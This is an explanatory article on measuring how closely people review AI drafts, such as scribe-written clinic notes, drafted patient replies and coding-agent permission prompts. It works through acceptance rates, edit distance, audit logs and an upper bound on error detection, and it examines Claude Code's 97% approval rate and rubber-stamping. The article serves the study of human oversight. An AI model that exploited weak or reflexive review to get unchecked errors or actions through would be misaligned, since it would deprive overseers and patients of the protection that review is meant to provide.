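# Measuring review depth from acceptance rates, edit distance and time on document

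## What review depth is and why it has to be inferred

Review depth is how much of a draft a reviewer examines before approving it, and how closely. Here, the drafts are text or code that an AI system produces and a person has to check before they take effect. Doctors sign visit notes that software wrote from a recording of the consultation, clinics send patients messages that a language model wrote, and programmers approve code changes from AI agents. Employers, hospitals and researchers want to know how thorough this checking is. They can seldom watch it, so they infer it from software logs, which show when the draft appeared, what the reviewer changed and when the approval came.

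### From consultation to signature

The clinic note is a good first case because researchers have described each step of its production. An ambient scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into five steps. A microphone records the voices, speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript with speaker labels, a language model drafts a note from the transcript, the clinician reviews the draft, and the approved text enters the patient's record. Kuhn (2026) points out in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* that each step works only from the output of the one before it. If the doctor notices a rash but never mentions it aloud, no later step can add it.

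| Step | What the software can record | What it has no record of |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The audio, with start and end times | Gestures, and findings nobody spoke aloud |
| Transcription | The words, with speaker labels | Whether words and labels match what people said |
| Drafting | The draft text and the time it appeared | Which facts from the visit belong in the note |
| Review | Openings of the note, views of other parts of the chart, edits and their times | Reading, comparison with memory, judgement |
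| Signature | The signer, the time, the final text | Why the signer thought the note good enough |

Products differ in how long they keep the audio and the transcript, and O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as the preferred practice where appropriate. So the best evidence for checking a note afterwards may be deleted within days.

The entries for the last two steps come mostly from the audit log. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) explains that certified health record systems must keep this log, which records each time a user views, edits or prints any part of a patient's record. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, which treats these logs as possible evidence in malpractice cases, also lists the edit history and when the system presented a note to a user.

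In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, the clinician prescribed paracetamol, up to two 500 mg tablets four times a day, but the scribe's note gave "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose. The study stopped at the draft, so nobody signed this note, but suppose a clinician opened it at 11:04 and signed it unchanged at 11:06. To correct the dose, the clinician would have had to read the line, remember saying two tablets, decide that the difference mattered and type the correction. Only the last step would appear in the log, so a clinician who failed at any earlier step would leave the same log as one who never looked. The two minutes are also ambiguous. Rule and colleagues note that analysts have to decide whether a gap between recorded actions means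 that someone was reading or had stepped away from the computer.

### Coverage and scrutiny

Review depth has two components. Coverage is the share of the draft, or of a pile of drafts, that the reviewer reads. Scrutiny is how well the reviewer checks what they read, and it can be expressed as the chance that they recognise an error in a passage they read. If errors were spread evenly over the text, the chance of catching one would be roughly coverage times scrutiny. A clinician who skims every line and recognises three errors in ten would then catch about 30% of them, as would one who opens three notes in ten and misses nothing in those. To catch more, the first would need to slow down and the second would need to open more notes.

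Fox and colleagues found that most of the failures they rated highly important were in a few places, including the allergy and medication lists, examination findings, and the diagnosis the clinician had spoken aloud. Suppose, using invented figures, that those passages make up 25% of the words and contain 60% of the serious errors. A reviewer who reads only those passages and recognises 90% of the serious errors in them catches 54% of all serious errors. Coverage of 25% would look poor in a log, even though reading those passages would be a fairly sensible use of two minutes.

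The scrutiny needed to catch an error also depends on the error. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cardiology clinic where the scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". Anyone who reads that line will notice the mistake. A note in the Fox census records that the symptoms affect the patient's sleep, though sleep never came up in the consultation. That sentence is plausible and well formed, so a person can read it with full attention and still approve it. Only a comparison with the conversation would expose the error.

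Review depth ranges from full review through spot-checking to rubber-stamping. Full review means reading every draft completely and checking its claims, so coverage is total and scrutiny is high. Spot-checking means closely reviewing only some drafts, or some parts of each, so coverage is lower but scrutiny is still high in the parts reviewed. Rubber-stamping means approving a draft without an examination that could have found an error. Scrutiny is close to zero and coverage hardly matters, since a clinician can scroll past every line of the paracetamol note and still be rubber-stamping it.

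### Draft errors, detections and preference edits

The practical test of review depth is the detection rate, *d*: of the drafts that contain a consequential error, the share in which the reviewer catches it. Two further quantities go with it. The draft error rate, *e*, is the share of drafts that contain a consequential error to begin with. The preference-edit rate, *p*, is the share of drafts that the reviewer changes for reasons of style or habit, correcting no error. (Together the three determine how many drafts pass unchanged, by a formula that belongs with acceptance rates.)

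An organisation that relies on human review wants to know *d* because it determines how many errors get through. Out of 100 drafts, 100 × *e* × (1 − *d*) go out with a consequential error. If *e* is 30%, that is 21 drafts when *d* is 30% and three when *d* is 90%. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Regulation can also depend on *d*. Fox and colleagues report that in Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, a classification that depends on the clinician's review.

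Review depth, *d*, can't be read from ordinary logs because they don't record how many drafts had errors. Suppose a clinician corrects ten drafts out of 100 and signs the other 90 unchanged. *d* is 100% if ten drafts had errors, but 33% if 30 did. The log is identical in both cases, since a draft with a missed error is recorded the same way as a correct draft.

An organisation can't simply borrow a figure for *e* from the literature either. In their census, Fox and colleagues had an AI model search 565 notes for possible errors. A panel of two models, the same one and one from a different family, then reviewed the candidates that the first model had rated important enough, with instructions to refute any they defensibly could. After that review, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one verified failure. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a fifth of the notes under different standards, the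 share ranged from 28% to 97%. If a clinic's clinicians correct 20 of every 100 drafts, that range would put *d* anywhere between 71% and 21%, even on the generous assumption that every correction counts as a catch under either standard.

Much of the difficulty is deciding which errors are "consequential". *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* had physicians rate each error in their own drafts from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if uncorrected, which at least makes the threshold explicit. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions in 50 AI drafts and compared them with notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same cases. In 21 of the 36 handwritten notes, the physician had left out the same item, so these omissions were probably minor. The study also found one fabrication, a splint and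 a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it and the least experienced one left it in, so *d* is five in six for that error. The researchers could calculate this only because they had established separately that the error was there. Planting errors in drafts is a deliberate way to create known errors for this calculation.

A count is also less clear when a draft has several errors, because a reviewer may fix some and miss others. The 177 faulty notes in the Fox census held roughly 265 distinct errors, about one and a half each. Treating each faulty draft as having one error keeps the arithmetic simple but ignores partial corrections.

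Corrections do not stand out from other edits, so the numerator is unclear too. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts and final versions of 200 notes and coded 713 edited passages. Many edits touched clinical facts, with 40% concerning tests, procedures or orders and 27% concerning medication. One clinician's change to an epilepsy drug's dose, from "one pump" to 500 mg, looks like a correction, while another's change from "pain" to "myalgia" looks like a preference. But Guo and colleagues could not determine from the text why anyone had made a given edit, and they did not check whether the draft or the revision was right. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* lists billing and legal scrutiny among the reasons for edits, alongside errors and missing details, and a phrase added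 to protect a bill is not clearly a correction or a preference.

Editing habits also differ widely. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), a group of 28 clinicians removed on average about eight times as many lay terms as the 175 moderate editors. Nothing suggests that they also caught eight times as many errors. Heavy editing also may not improve a note. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI system interviewed patients in simulated visits, and physicians edited and authorised its notes. The physicians edited often, mostly to shorten the notes, but an independent panel found no statistically significant gain in the quality of care the edited notes reflected. Some edits may still have corrected errors, but too few to change the panel's scores.

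### Errors and omissions

A reviewer who reads the whole note will come across any wrong statement in it, but an omission is something the consultation established and the note doesn't record. Coverage can't measure review for omissions because there is no passage to read. A clinician can read every word of a note without noticing that an allergy is missing. To find omissions, the reviewer has to list what the note should contain, using memory, the transcript or a checklist, and then look for each item.

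This affects *d* heavily if omissions are common, and most counts suggest they are. In three audits with human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in AI-written notes. The Fox census, which used a stricter standard for what counts as missing, found 23%. If omissions made up 60% of consequential errors, a reviewer who checked every printed statement perfectly but didn't look for omissions would have a *d* of about 40%.

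The clearest evidence that catching omissions is a separate problem from catching added or altered content comes from AI judges. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed, added or altered a single fact in each note and measured how often a judge with access to the transcript scored the flawed version below the intact one. Eight judge designs did so at rates of 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where chance is 0.5. Rewording the instructions barely helped. Making the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help, but the better of two such methods flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions.

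People may have the same weakness, but this is less certain than the literature often implies. Kuhn expects omissions to be harder for clinicians to notice, as do O'Kane and colleagues, and *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) gives automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine's output, as a reason. These expectations are reasonable, but they are not measurements. In the one direct comparison that Fox and colleagues cite, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted patient messages. Physicians caught omissions about as often as wrong statements, and only a quarter to a third of either. Clinicians had an easier task in *CARE* (2026), with the source document beside an AI summary and explicit instructions to mark what was missing. Fox and colleagues cite a recall of 50.4% from that study and call it an optimistic upper bound.

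Omissions are harder to catch in the sense that finding them takes more than reading what is there, and nothing on the page prompts the reviewer to look for them. There is no proof that clinicians miss omissions more often than false statements. The low detection rates for both are arguably the more worrying result, and anyone estimating *d* would be safer using a separate rate for each than assuming one can stand in for the other.

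### Direct observation

Watching reviewers would answer some of these questions. Eye tracking comes closest to measuring coverage, because it can show which parts of a record a clinician reads fully and which they overlook, as *Clinicians' Visual Attention During Suicide Screening Encounters* notes. But it is a laboratory method. The pilot study *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* had three radiologists and had to discard part of its data because the equipment captured too little of their gaze. Even a steady gaze on the paracetamol line would not show whether the clinician remembered the second tablet. Screen recordings are easier to make, but somebody has to watch them, and they show what was on display, which may not be what the clinician was looking at.

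People also tend to behave differently when they know they are being watched, which is called the Hawthorne effect. *EHR-derived cognitive load is associated with guideline-concordant statin initiation in primary care* gives this effect as one reason for using log data. A reviewer under observation is likely to review more carefully than usual, so observation may not show how they normally review.

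Asking reviewers about their review is easier than inferring its depth, and interviews can bring out reasons for an edit that no log contains. But self-reports are a weak measure of depth because people report only what they noticed, remember and are willing to say. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes this limit for self-reports in general. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all the documentation the software generated, but respondents could not have reported errors they had missed.

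The number of notes also makes it hard to survey physicians about each one. In the pilot behind *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe in two months and filled in the error survey for 356 of them, under 5%. The audit log covers every note and every signer without extra effort from anyone. Hospitals already kept it before they adopted scribes, because they need to know who has opened whose record.

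## Acceptance rates and what they can show

The acceptance rate, the share of drafts that reviewers let through, is the simplest number to take from an audit log, because it requires only counting two kinds of event, without reading the drafts. The rate alone doesn't show how carefully reviewers check. Vendors and researchers count quite different events as acceptance, and even a well-defined rate depends on the quality of the drafts as well as the care of the reviewers. A rate near 100% may reflect good drafts rather than a lack of checking, and a low rate may reflect poor ones.

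### What counts as acceptance

At least six different actions go by the name.

| Action counted as acceptance | When it happens | What a refusal can mean besides a caught error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a reply from the draft instead of a blank page | Before any editing | The draft was too long, or the clinician prefers their own words |
| Inserting a code suggestion | Usually before the code has run | The programmer had something else in mind |
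| Signing a note unchanged | At the end of the review | The clinician changed the wording or layout |
| Approving a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main program | At the end, often after several rounds of changes | The project did not want the feature |
| Allowing an AI agent to run a command or open a file | Before the agent acts | The user prefers another approach |
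| Leaving a recommendation in place, as when an official keeps a computed risk score | When the decision takes effect | The official knows something the system does not |

People do most of their checking after they start from a draft or insert a suggestion. A programmer may insert ten lines to see whether they run and then delete eight, but the insertion will still count as an acceptance in the log. Approval of a pull request comes late enough to reflect more of the checking, but the approved version may differ a good deal from the one the AI first submitted. Rejections are also hard to interpret. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite a study of 600 rejected pull requests from AI agents in which unwanted features were among the reasons for rejection.

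From here on, the acceptance rate *A* means the share of drafts that pass without change. Signing a note unchanged counts as acceptance, and so does allowing an agent's action, if the agent's request is treated as the draft. Starting from a draft does not count. A clinician who starts every reply from the draft and then rewrites all of them would have a rate of 100% if starting from a draft counted, but has a rate of 0% under this definition. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafted replies and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use.

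### Which drafts go into the total

In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. Software drafted a reply to every patient message, and the professional could start from the draft, start from scratch or use the ordinary reply window. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that the study covered more than 55,000 messages and that the professionals chose "Start with Draft" in 19.4% of the cases where the software showed a draft.

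However, 80% of the messages got no reply, though the software had written a draft for each. If the 19.4% covers only the messages that did get a reply, the professionals used about 4% of all the drafts. Someone deciding whether the software is worth its cost might want the 4%. The 19.4% is more relevant to review depth, since a draft that nobody sent had no review to measure.

A Dutch study gives three figures for how often physicians used the same set of drafts. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, examined 919 replies that 100 physicians at a large academic hospital sent over 16 weeks. The physicians started from the draft in 529 replies, or 58%, which is three times the New York rate. Some of them may have clicked on the draft by mistake and deleted it, so the researchers also compared the wording of each draft with the reply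 that was sent. Only 227 of the 529 replies, or 43%, met the lenient threshold of a 10% word match. Those 227 were 25% of all replies. None of the three figures is *A*, because a reply can pass the threshold after heavy rewriting.

The 58% and the wide variation in editing do not show that use of the drafts was safe, although Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues infer this from them. Careful and careless physicians could both have produced a rate of 58%. The study compared wording and measured times, but it did not count errors in the drafts or in the replies that patients received.

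The total is also ambiguous for clinic notes. The scribes that Guo and colleagues studied draft the history, the plan and other sections separately, and clinicians choose which sections to insert. If a clinician keeps the history as drafted and edits the plan, *A* is 50% when counted by section and 0% when counted by note. A section the clinician never inserts isn't in the total. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that some clinicians use only the sections they consider reliable. That habit would raise *A* even if clinicians read no more closely, because the sections they insert need fewer corrections.

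### Three quantities behind one rate

Suppose the total is settled and *A* really is the share of drafts that pass unchanged. A draft passes unchanged if the reviewer makes no preference edit and corrects no consequential error. The chance of no preference edit is 1 − *p*. For a correction to happen, the draft has to contain an error, which has probability *e*, and the reviewer has to catch it, which has probability *d*. So the chance of no correction is 1 − *e* × *d*. Multiplying the two gives

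*A* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *e* × *d*)

The formula assumes that reviewers change every draft in which they catch an error. It also assumes that they never "correct" something that was right, or that such changes count towards *p*. Finally, multiplying the rates assumes that preference edits are equally common in drafts with and without a caught error. This is the weakest of the three assumptions, since a reviewer who reads closely enough to catch a wrong dose will probably also notice a clumsy sentence. If *p* is 10% and reviewers correct errors in 5% of drafts, the formula gives an *A* of 85.5%. *A* would be 90% if all the corrections fell on drafts that the reviewers were restyling anyway, and 85% if none did.

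Suppose 5% of an organisation's drafts contain a consequential error, and its reviewers catch every error and make preference edits in 10% of drafts. A year later, its acceptance rate has risen from 85.5% to 89.1%. At least three changes could explain the rise.

| What changed | *e* | *p* | *d* | *A* | Errors missed per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 10% | 100% | 85.5% | 0 |
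| Reviewers catch far fewer errors | 5% | 10% | 20% | 89.1% | 40 |
| The drafts contain fewer errors | 1% | 10% | 100% | 89.1% | 0 |
| Reviewers restyle less | 5% | about 6% | 100% | 89.1% | 0 |

The acceptance rate is the same in all three cases, even though the review has almost collapsed in one and nothing is wrong with it in the other two.

Measuring *e* separately would rule out better drafts as the explanation, but the organisation would also need a very accurate figure for *p*. With *A* at 89.1% and *e* at 5%, the formula gives a *d* of 20% if *p* is 10%, 42% if *p* is 9% and 63% if *p* is 8%. Nobody can currently measure preference edits that precisely. Even on the easier question of what an edit was about, Guo and colleagues' eight coders agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

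However, *d* can have only a small effect on *A*. The acceptance rate differs by (1 − *p*) × *e* between reviewers who catch everything and reviewers who catch nothing, which is 4.5 percentage points in the example. A new house style could easily change the acceptance rate by more than that.

The pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* shows how small the effect can be. The vendor could supply editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had left 143 of those unedited, so *A* was 14.9%. In the error survey, physicians reported errors that posed a serious risk in 5.3% of drafts, which gives *e*. Because *e* counts only serious errors, *p* includes corrections of minor ones. *p* is about 84% if the physicians caught every serious error and about 85% if they caught none. The acceptance rate therefore gives a good estimate of how often these physicians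 changed drafts for other reasons, but practically no information about *d*.

The New York portal study has the best evidence that acceptance rises with the quality of the drafts. During the study, staff refined the prompts that tell the model how to write a reply, and use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians. Mandal and colleagues also found that the professionals preferred short, informative drafts. Physicians favoured shorter drafts and support staff more empathetic ones. These preferences mostly concern length and tone, so the improvement may have had little to do with accuracy. The study was observational, and some of the rise could come from people getting used to the tool over ten months. The changes to the prompts still make a decline in checking an unlikely explanation, but a manager who saw only the acceptance rate could not rule it out.

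In the Dutch hospital, all specialties used the same prompts, which the researchers didn't change during the study. Oncologists started from the draft in 21% of replies, neurologists in 95% and orthopaedic surgeons in all 27 of theirs. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that generic drafts may suit procedural questions better than complex ones. They didn't ask the physicians why, but differences in the messages seem a more natural explanation than oncologists being several times as careful as surgeons.

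Acceptance can also rise because of how software presents its output. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was correct. If a vendor adds a confident rationale to each draft, *e* does not change, but reviewers may catch fewer errors, which raises *A*.

### An upper limit on the detection rate

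One inference about *d* does hold, and it needs neither *p* nor the assumption about independence. Whenever a reviewer catches an error, the draft changes. So the share of drafts that change, 1 − *A*, must be at least as large as the share in which reviewers catch an error, *e* × *d*. Dividing by *e* gives

*d* ≤ (1 − *A*) / *e*

Suppose reviewers accept 97% of drafts unchanged (*A*) and 10% of drafts contain an error (*e*). Of 1,000 drafts, 100 contain an error and reviewers change 30. Even if all 30 changes correct errors, 70 faulty drafts go through, so reviewers catch at most 30% of the faulty drafts. If ten of the changes are only about style, they catch at most 20%.

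Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same logic to people who supervise AI systems in software security. He proposes comparing how often they override the machine with its measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine with known errors isn't reviewing. In the formula, *d* is zero when *A* is 100%. The comparison needs a large enough number of decisions, though. At an error rate of 2%, there is a 36% chance that 50 decisions contain no errors, in which case even a perfectly careful supervisor would have nothing to override.

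The limit is informative only when reviewers change fewer drafts than contain errors. In the clinical notes pilot, physicians changed 85% of drafts and found serious errors in 5.3%, so the limit on *d* is 1,600%, which rules nothing out. Counting minor errors as well would not help. Physicians had some concern about 32% of the drafts, and Kuhn mentions a study that found at least one error in 70%. Even if *e* were 70%, the limit would be above 100%. The test can therefore expose reviewers who change very little but not reviewers who change a lot. For example, a physician who deletes one comma from every note and reads nothing else has an *A* of zero and will always pass.

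The estimate of *e* also has to come from a source other than the review itself. If the organisation with 1,000 drafts used the 30 changes as its count of errors, the limit on *d* would be 100% no matter how careless its reviewers were. The error figures from the clinical notes pilot have a milder form of this problem, because the physicians assessed drafts from their own visits and could overlook the same error twice.

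A better method is to have someone else check a random sample of drafts against the recordings, using a fixed definition of a consequential error. The sample has to be fairly large and come from the same period and the same kind of work as the acceptance rate. If the checker finds errors in 10 of 100 drafts, the true rate could plausibly be between 5.5% and 17%. With *A* at 97%, the limit on *d* then ranges from 55% down to 17%.

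Overestimating *e* makes the limit too strict, and the organisation may then accuse careful reviewers of missing errors that were never there. An underestimate only makes the limit looser than it could be, and the limit is still correct. An organisation that wants to be fair to its reviewers should therefore use the lower end of the range, which here means saying that they caught at most 55%.

### The 97% approval rate in Claude Code

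Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes code and runs commands. In manual mode, it prompts the user for permission before it acts. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it infers from the high rate that many users approve by reflex instead of reviewing each one.

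Surveys of developers give this inference some support. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 107 others about permission prompts. Of those surveyed, 34% said they skim the requests and 21% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds, and another said there was no way to go through all the requests.

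Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share for any single type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who had not, though this may be partly because they use agents more.

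Many users do click through, then. Anthropic's announcement leads with the 97% approval rate, but whether that rate is evidence of clicking through depends on *e*, the share of requests that deserved a refusal. The share of those bad requests that users refused, *d*, can be at most 3% divided by *e*, so the approval rate proves that users missed something only if *e* is above 3%.

The nearest available figure suggests that *e* could be well below 3%. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified almost a million actions that agents took through the company's API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This figure is a rough guide at best, because the actions came from many products besides Claude Code. Many irreversible actions, such as sending a customer an email, are also what the user wanted, and a reversible action can still be a mistake worth refusing.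 But if *e* were 0.8%, a user who refused every bad request and nothing else would approve 99.2% of prompts, and actual users refuse almost four times as many prompts as that user would.

Users may also sensibly save their attention for the requests that need it most. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Someone who approves a hundred requests to read a file without checking them, then rejects one to delete a folder, would have a 99% approval rate despite spot-checking rather well.

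People also check the agent's work at points other than the prompt. About half of the respondents (52%) look at the result once the agent has finished, and 69% step in while it is working. This is consistent with logs from Claude Code, in which Anthropic found that people with around ten sessions behind them interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. Not every interruption is a caught error, since some users stop the agent because it is slow or because they have what they need. Checking afterwards also can't replace checking beforehand when an action does its damage at once, as Wu and colleagues point out with the example of a command that deletes data.

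The 97% may also understate how readily users approve, because no prompts appear once a user switches on full automatic approval. New users do this in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions behind them do it in more than 40%. If the most trusting users are the ones who switch it on, those who still answer prompts are a comparatively careful group. The rate is also a share of prompts, not users, so a few people who run long sessions and approve everything could account for much of it.

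Anthropic is probably right that many users click through the prompts. Between a fifth and a third of developers admit to some form of it, and people rarely exaggerate their own carelessness. The approval rate adds very little to this evidence. If 0.8% of requests were bad and users refused about 2% of requests for other reasons, they would approve 97.0% of prompts if they caught every bad request and 97.8% if they caught none.

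## Edit distance and the depth of edits

A note with one deleted comma and a note with a rewritten treatment plan count the same in the acceptance rate, because the clinician changed both. Edit distance distinguishes them by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final version. Software can compute it for every note from the two texts alone. But how much text changes depends on the clinician's editing habits and the quality of the draft, as well as on how closely the clinician read it.

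### How the distance is calculated

Levenshtein distance, the usual version of edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Suppose a draft reads "no chest pain today" and the clinician changes it to "chest pain on exertion". Comparing the words position by position gives four substitutions, because no word is in the same place in both texts. Deleting "no", replacing "today" with "on" and inserting "exertion" takes only three changes, so the distance in words is three.

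A program computes the edit distance between a draft and the final text by filling in a table. Each cell holds the distance between the draft up to that row and the final text up to that column.

| | (nothing) | chest | pain | on | exertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| no | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| chest | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| pain | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| today | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

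The top row counts words to insert, and the left column counts words to delete. For every other cell, the program calculates three values and keeps the lowest. The value above plus one represents deleting the draft's word, and the value to the left plus one represents inserting the final text's word. The third is the value diagonally up and to the left, plus one only if the two words differ. Where "chest" meets "chest", the program copies the diagonal 1, which counts the deletion of "no". The bottom right cell gives the distance for the whole sentence, which is 3.

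Programs can also compare characters instead of words. Deleting "no" and the space after it counts as one edit in words and three in characters, so a distance is hard to interpret without its unit.

A raw edit count grows with the length of the text, so most studies divide it by a length, though not always the same one. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) divides character edits by the length of the longer text, which keeps the result between 0% and 100%. The vendor in the ambient-scribe pilot at the University of California, Davis, divided word edits by the number of words in the final note. If a clinician cuts a 300-word draft to 100 words, the first method gives 67% and the second gives 200%. The pilot calls its result the percentage of AI-generated words changed, but the count also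 includes words the physician added.

Both methods treat a moved paragraph as text deleted in one place and inserted in another, so moving 40 words can count as up to 80 edits. Translation edit rate (TER), a measure from machine translation research, counts moving a block as one edit. *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019) describes a variant called HTER, which compares a machine translation with a human editor's revision of it. Comparing an AI draft with the signed note works the same way.

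BLEU and ROUGE count shared word sequences instead of edits. BLEU is based on the share of the draft's sequences that appear in the final text, and the basic form of ROUGE is based on the share of the final text's sequences that appear in the draft. In the chest pain example, the texts share two of four words and one of three two-word sequences. Devatine and Abraham (2024) point out in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* that these scores handle paraphrase poorly. A synonym counts as a complete mismatch. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words in context, handles synonyms better but can miss changes of structure.

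### A small edit and a large one

None of these measures reflects what a change means for the patient. If a physician deletes "no" from "no chest pain" in a 300-word note, the edit distance is one word whether or not the patient had chest pain. The deletion may be the most important correction in the note if the patient did have chest pain, but it is a dangerous mistake if not.

Suppose another physician tidies the history in a note of the same length. She cuts "He has been getting headaches for about two weeks and says they are worse in the morning" to "Headaches for about two weeks, worse in the morning", deleting eight of the 17 words without changing the meaning. If she condenses a 170-word history at this rate, she deletes 80 words.

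| Measure | "No" deleted | History condensed |
|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 1 | 80 |
| Edits as a share of the longer text | 0.3% | 27% |
| Edits as a share of the final note | 0.3% | 36% |
| Share of the draft's words kept (BLEU, single words) | 99.7% | 73% |
| Share of the final note's words found in the draft (ROUGE, single words) | 100% | 100% |

TER gives the same figures as the third row because neither physician moved a block of text. The ROUGE score is 100% in both cases because neither added a word. On every other measure, the tidying looks like a much deeper edit than the change to the chest pain.

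A distance of zero is just as ambiguous, since it fits a careful reading of a good draft as well as no reading at all. It also fits a physician who changes a dose, checks the chart and changes it back, because the distance compares only the first and last versions. (A keystroke record would show the detour.)

How suspicious an edit distance of zero is depends on how often the reviewer restyles drafts. A physician who restyles 85% of the notes she reads will leave at most 15% unedited, so a long run of unedited notes suggests that she has stopped reading or that the drafts have come to match her style. A physician who restyles only 10% will leave about 90% of good drafts unedited when he reads carefully and 100% when he doesn't read them, so an unedited note is hardly evidence of whether he read it.

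### The ambient-scribe pilot

In the Davis pilot, reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a note, counting the 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) that they left unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Technical problems limited the metric to 12.7% of the pilot's notes, and 97% of those came from family practice and internal medicine. Some physicians wrote as few as ten notes with the scribe, so the extreme averages may be based on very few notes.

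Comparing specialties suggests that much of the editing had little to do with errors. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice. Yet they gave the maximum quality score to at least three quarters of their drafts in the pilot's separate error survey, while family doctors did not. Only three of these specialists took part, with 21 notes in the editing data and 26 in the survey, so the evidence is only suggestive. But physicians who rewrite a third of a draft they find no fault with are presumably editing for style or for the needs of their specialty.

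The same survey found omissions in 18% of drafts, invented statements in 11.5% and material wrongly carried over from the conversation in 9.3%. The pilot doesn't report how much physicians edited the notes in which they had found errors, so it doesn't show whether the serious errors, found in 5.3% of drafts, entered patients' records through the 14.9% of notes left unedited.

The number of serious errors in the 143 unedited notes is uncertain because it depends on how physicians reviewed them. If serious errors were as common in the 960 notes as in the survey, about 51 of those notes had one. If physicians left the 143 notes unedited without reading them, and those drafts were no better or worse than the rest, about eight would contain a serious error. If physicians read all 143 carefully and found nothing wrong, the number would be close to zero. It would exceed eight only if physicians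 skipped their review when the drafts were unusually bad, perhaps after long and complicated visits.

A physician can edit a note and still miss a serious error, for example by fixing the spelling of a name but not the wrong dose below it. But a small edit can correct a serious error. The survey's examples of such errors include a wrong medication dose and a false statement that the patient has diabetes. A physician could correct either by changing a few words, so a note with 1% of its words changed may have had a very valuable review.

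### What clinicians change and why

Reading the edits gives a better idea of what reviewers are doing than counting them. In the content analysis from the University of California, Irvine, Guo and colleagues used software to align drafts and final versions from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. The software found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements in the 713 passages that the researchers then coded. Many edits were to tests and medication, while 30% of the passages had a change to symptoms and 26% had a change to a diagnosis. Only 12% had a change of terminology, and 7% had a change of tone or degree of certainty.

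This suggests that clinicians mostly edit content, but the percentages are shares of passages, not words. A passage in which a clinician changes "due to" to "likely due to" counts as much as one in which she rewrites several paragraphs as a numbered plan. Clinicians often restructured notes by turning dense paragraphs into lists, moving social history into its own section and cutting repetition, and such changes could easily make up most of the edit distance. In another note, a clinician replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, with a suspected drug reaction after a negative blood test. That edit takes only a few words but could change the patient's treatment. The sample contained only notes with edits, so it provides no information about notes that clinicians left unchanged.

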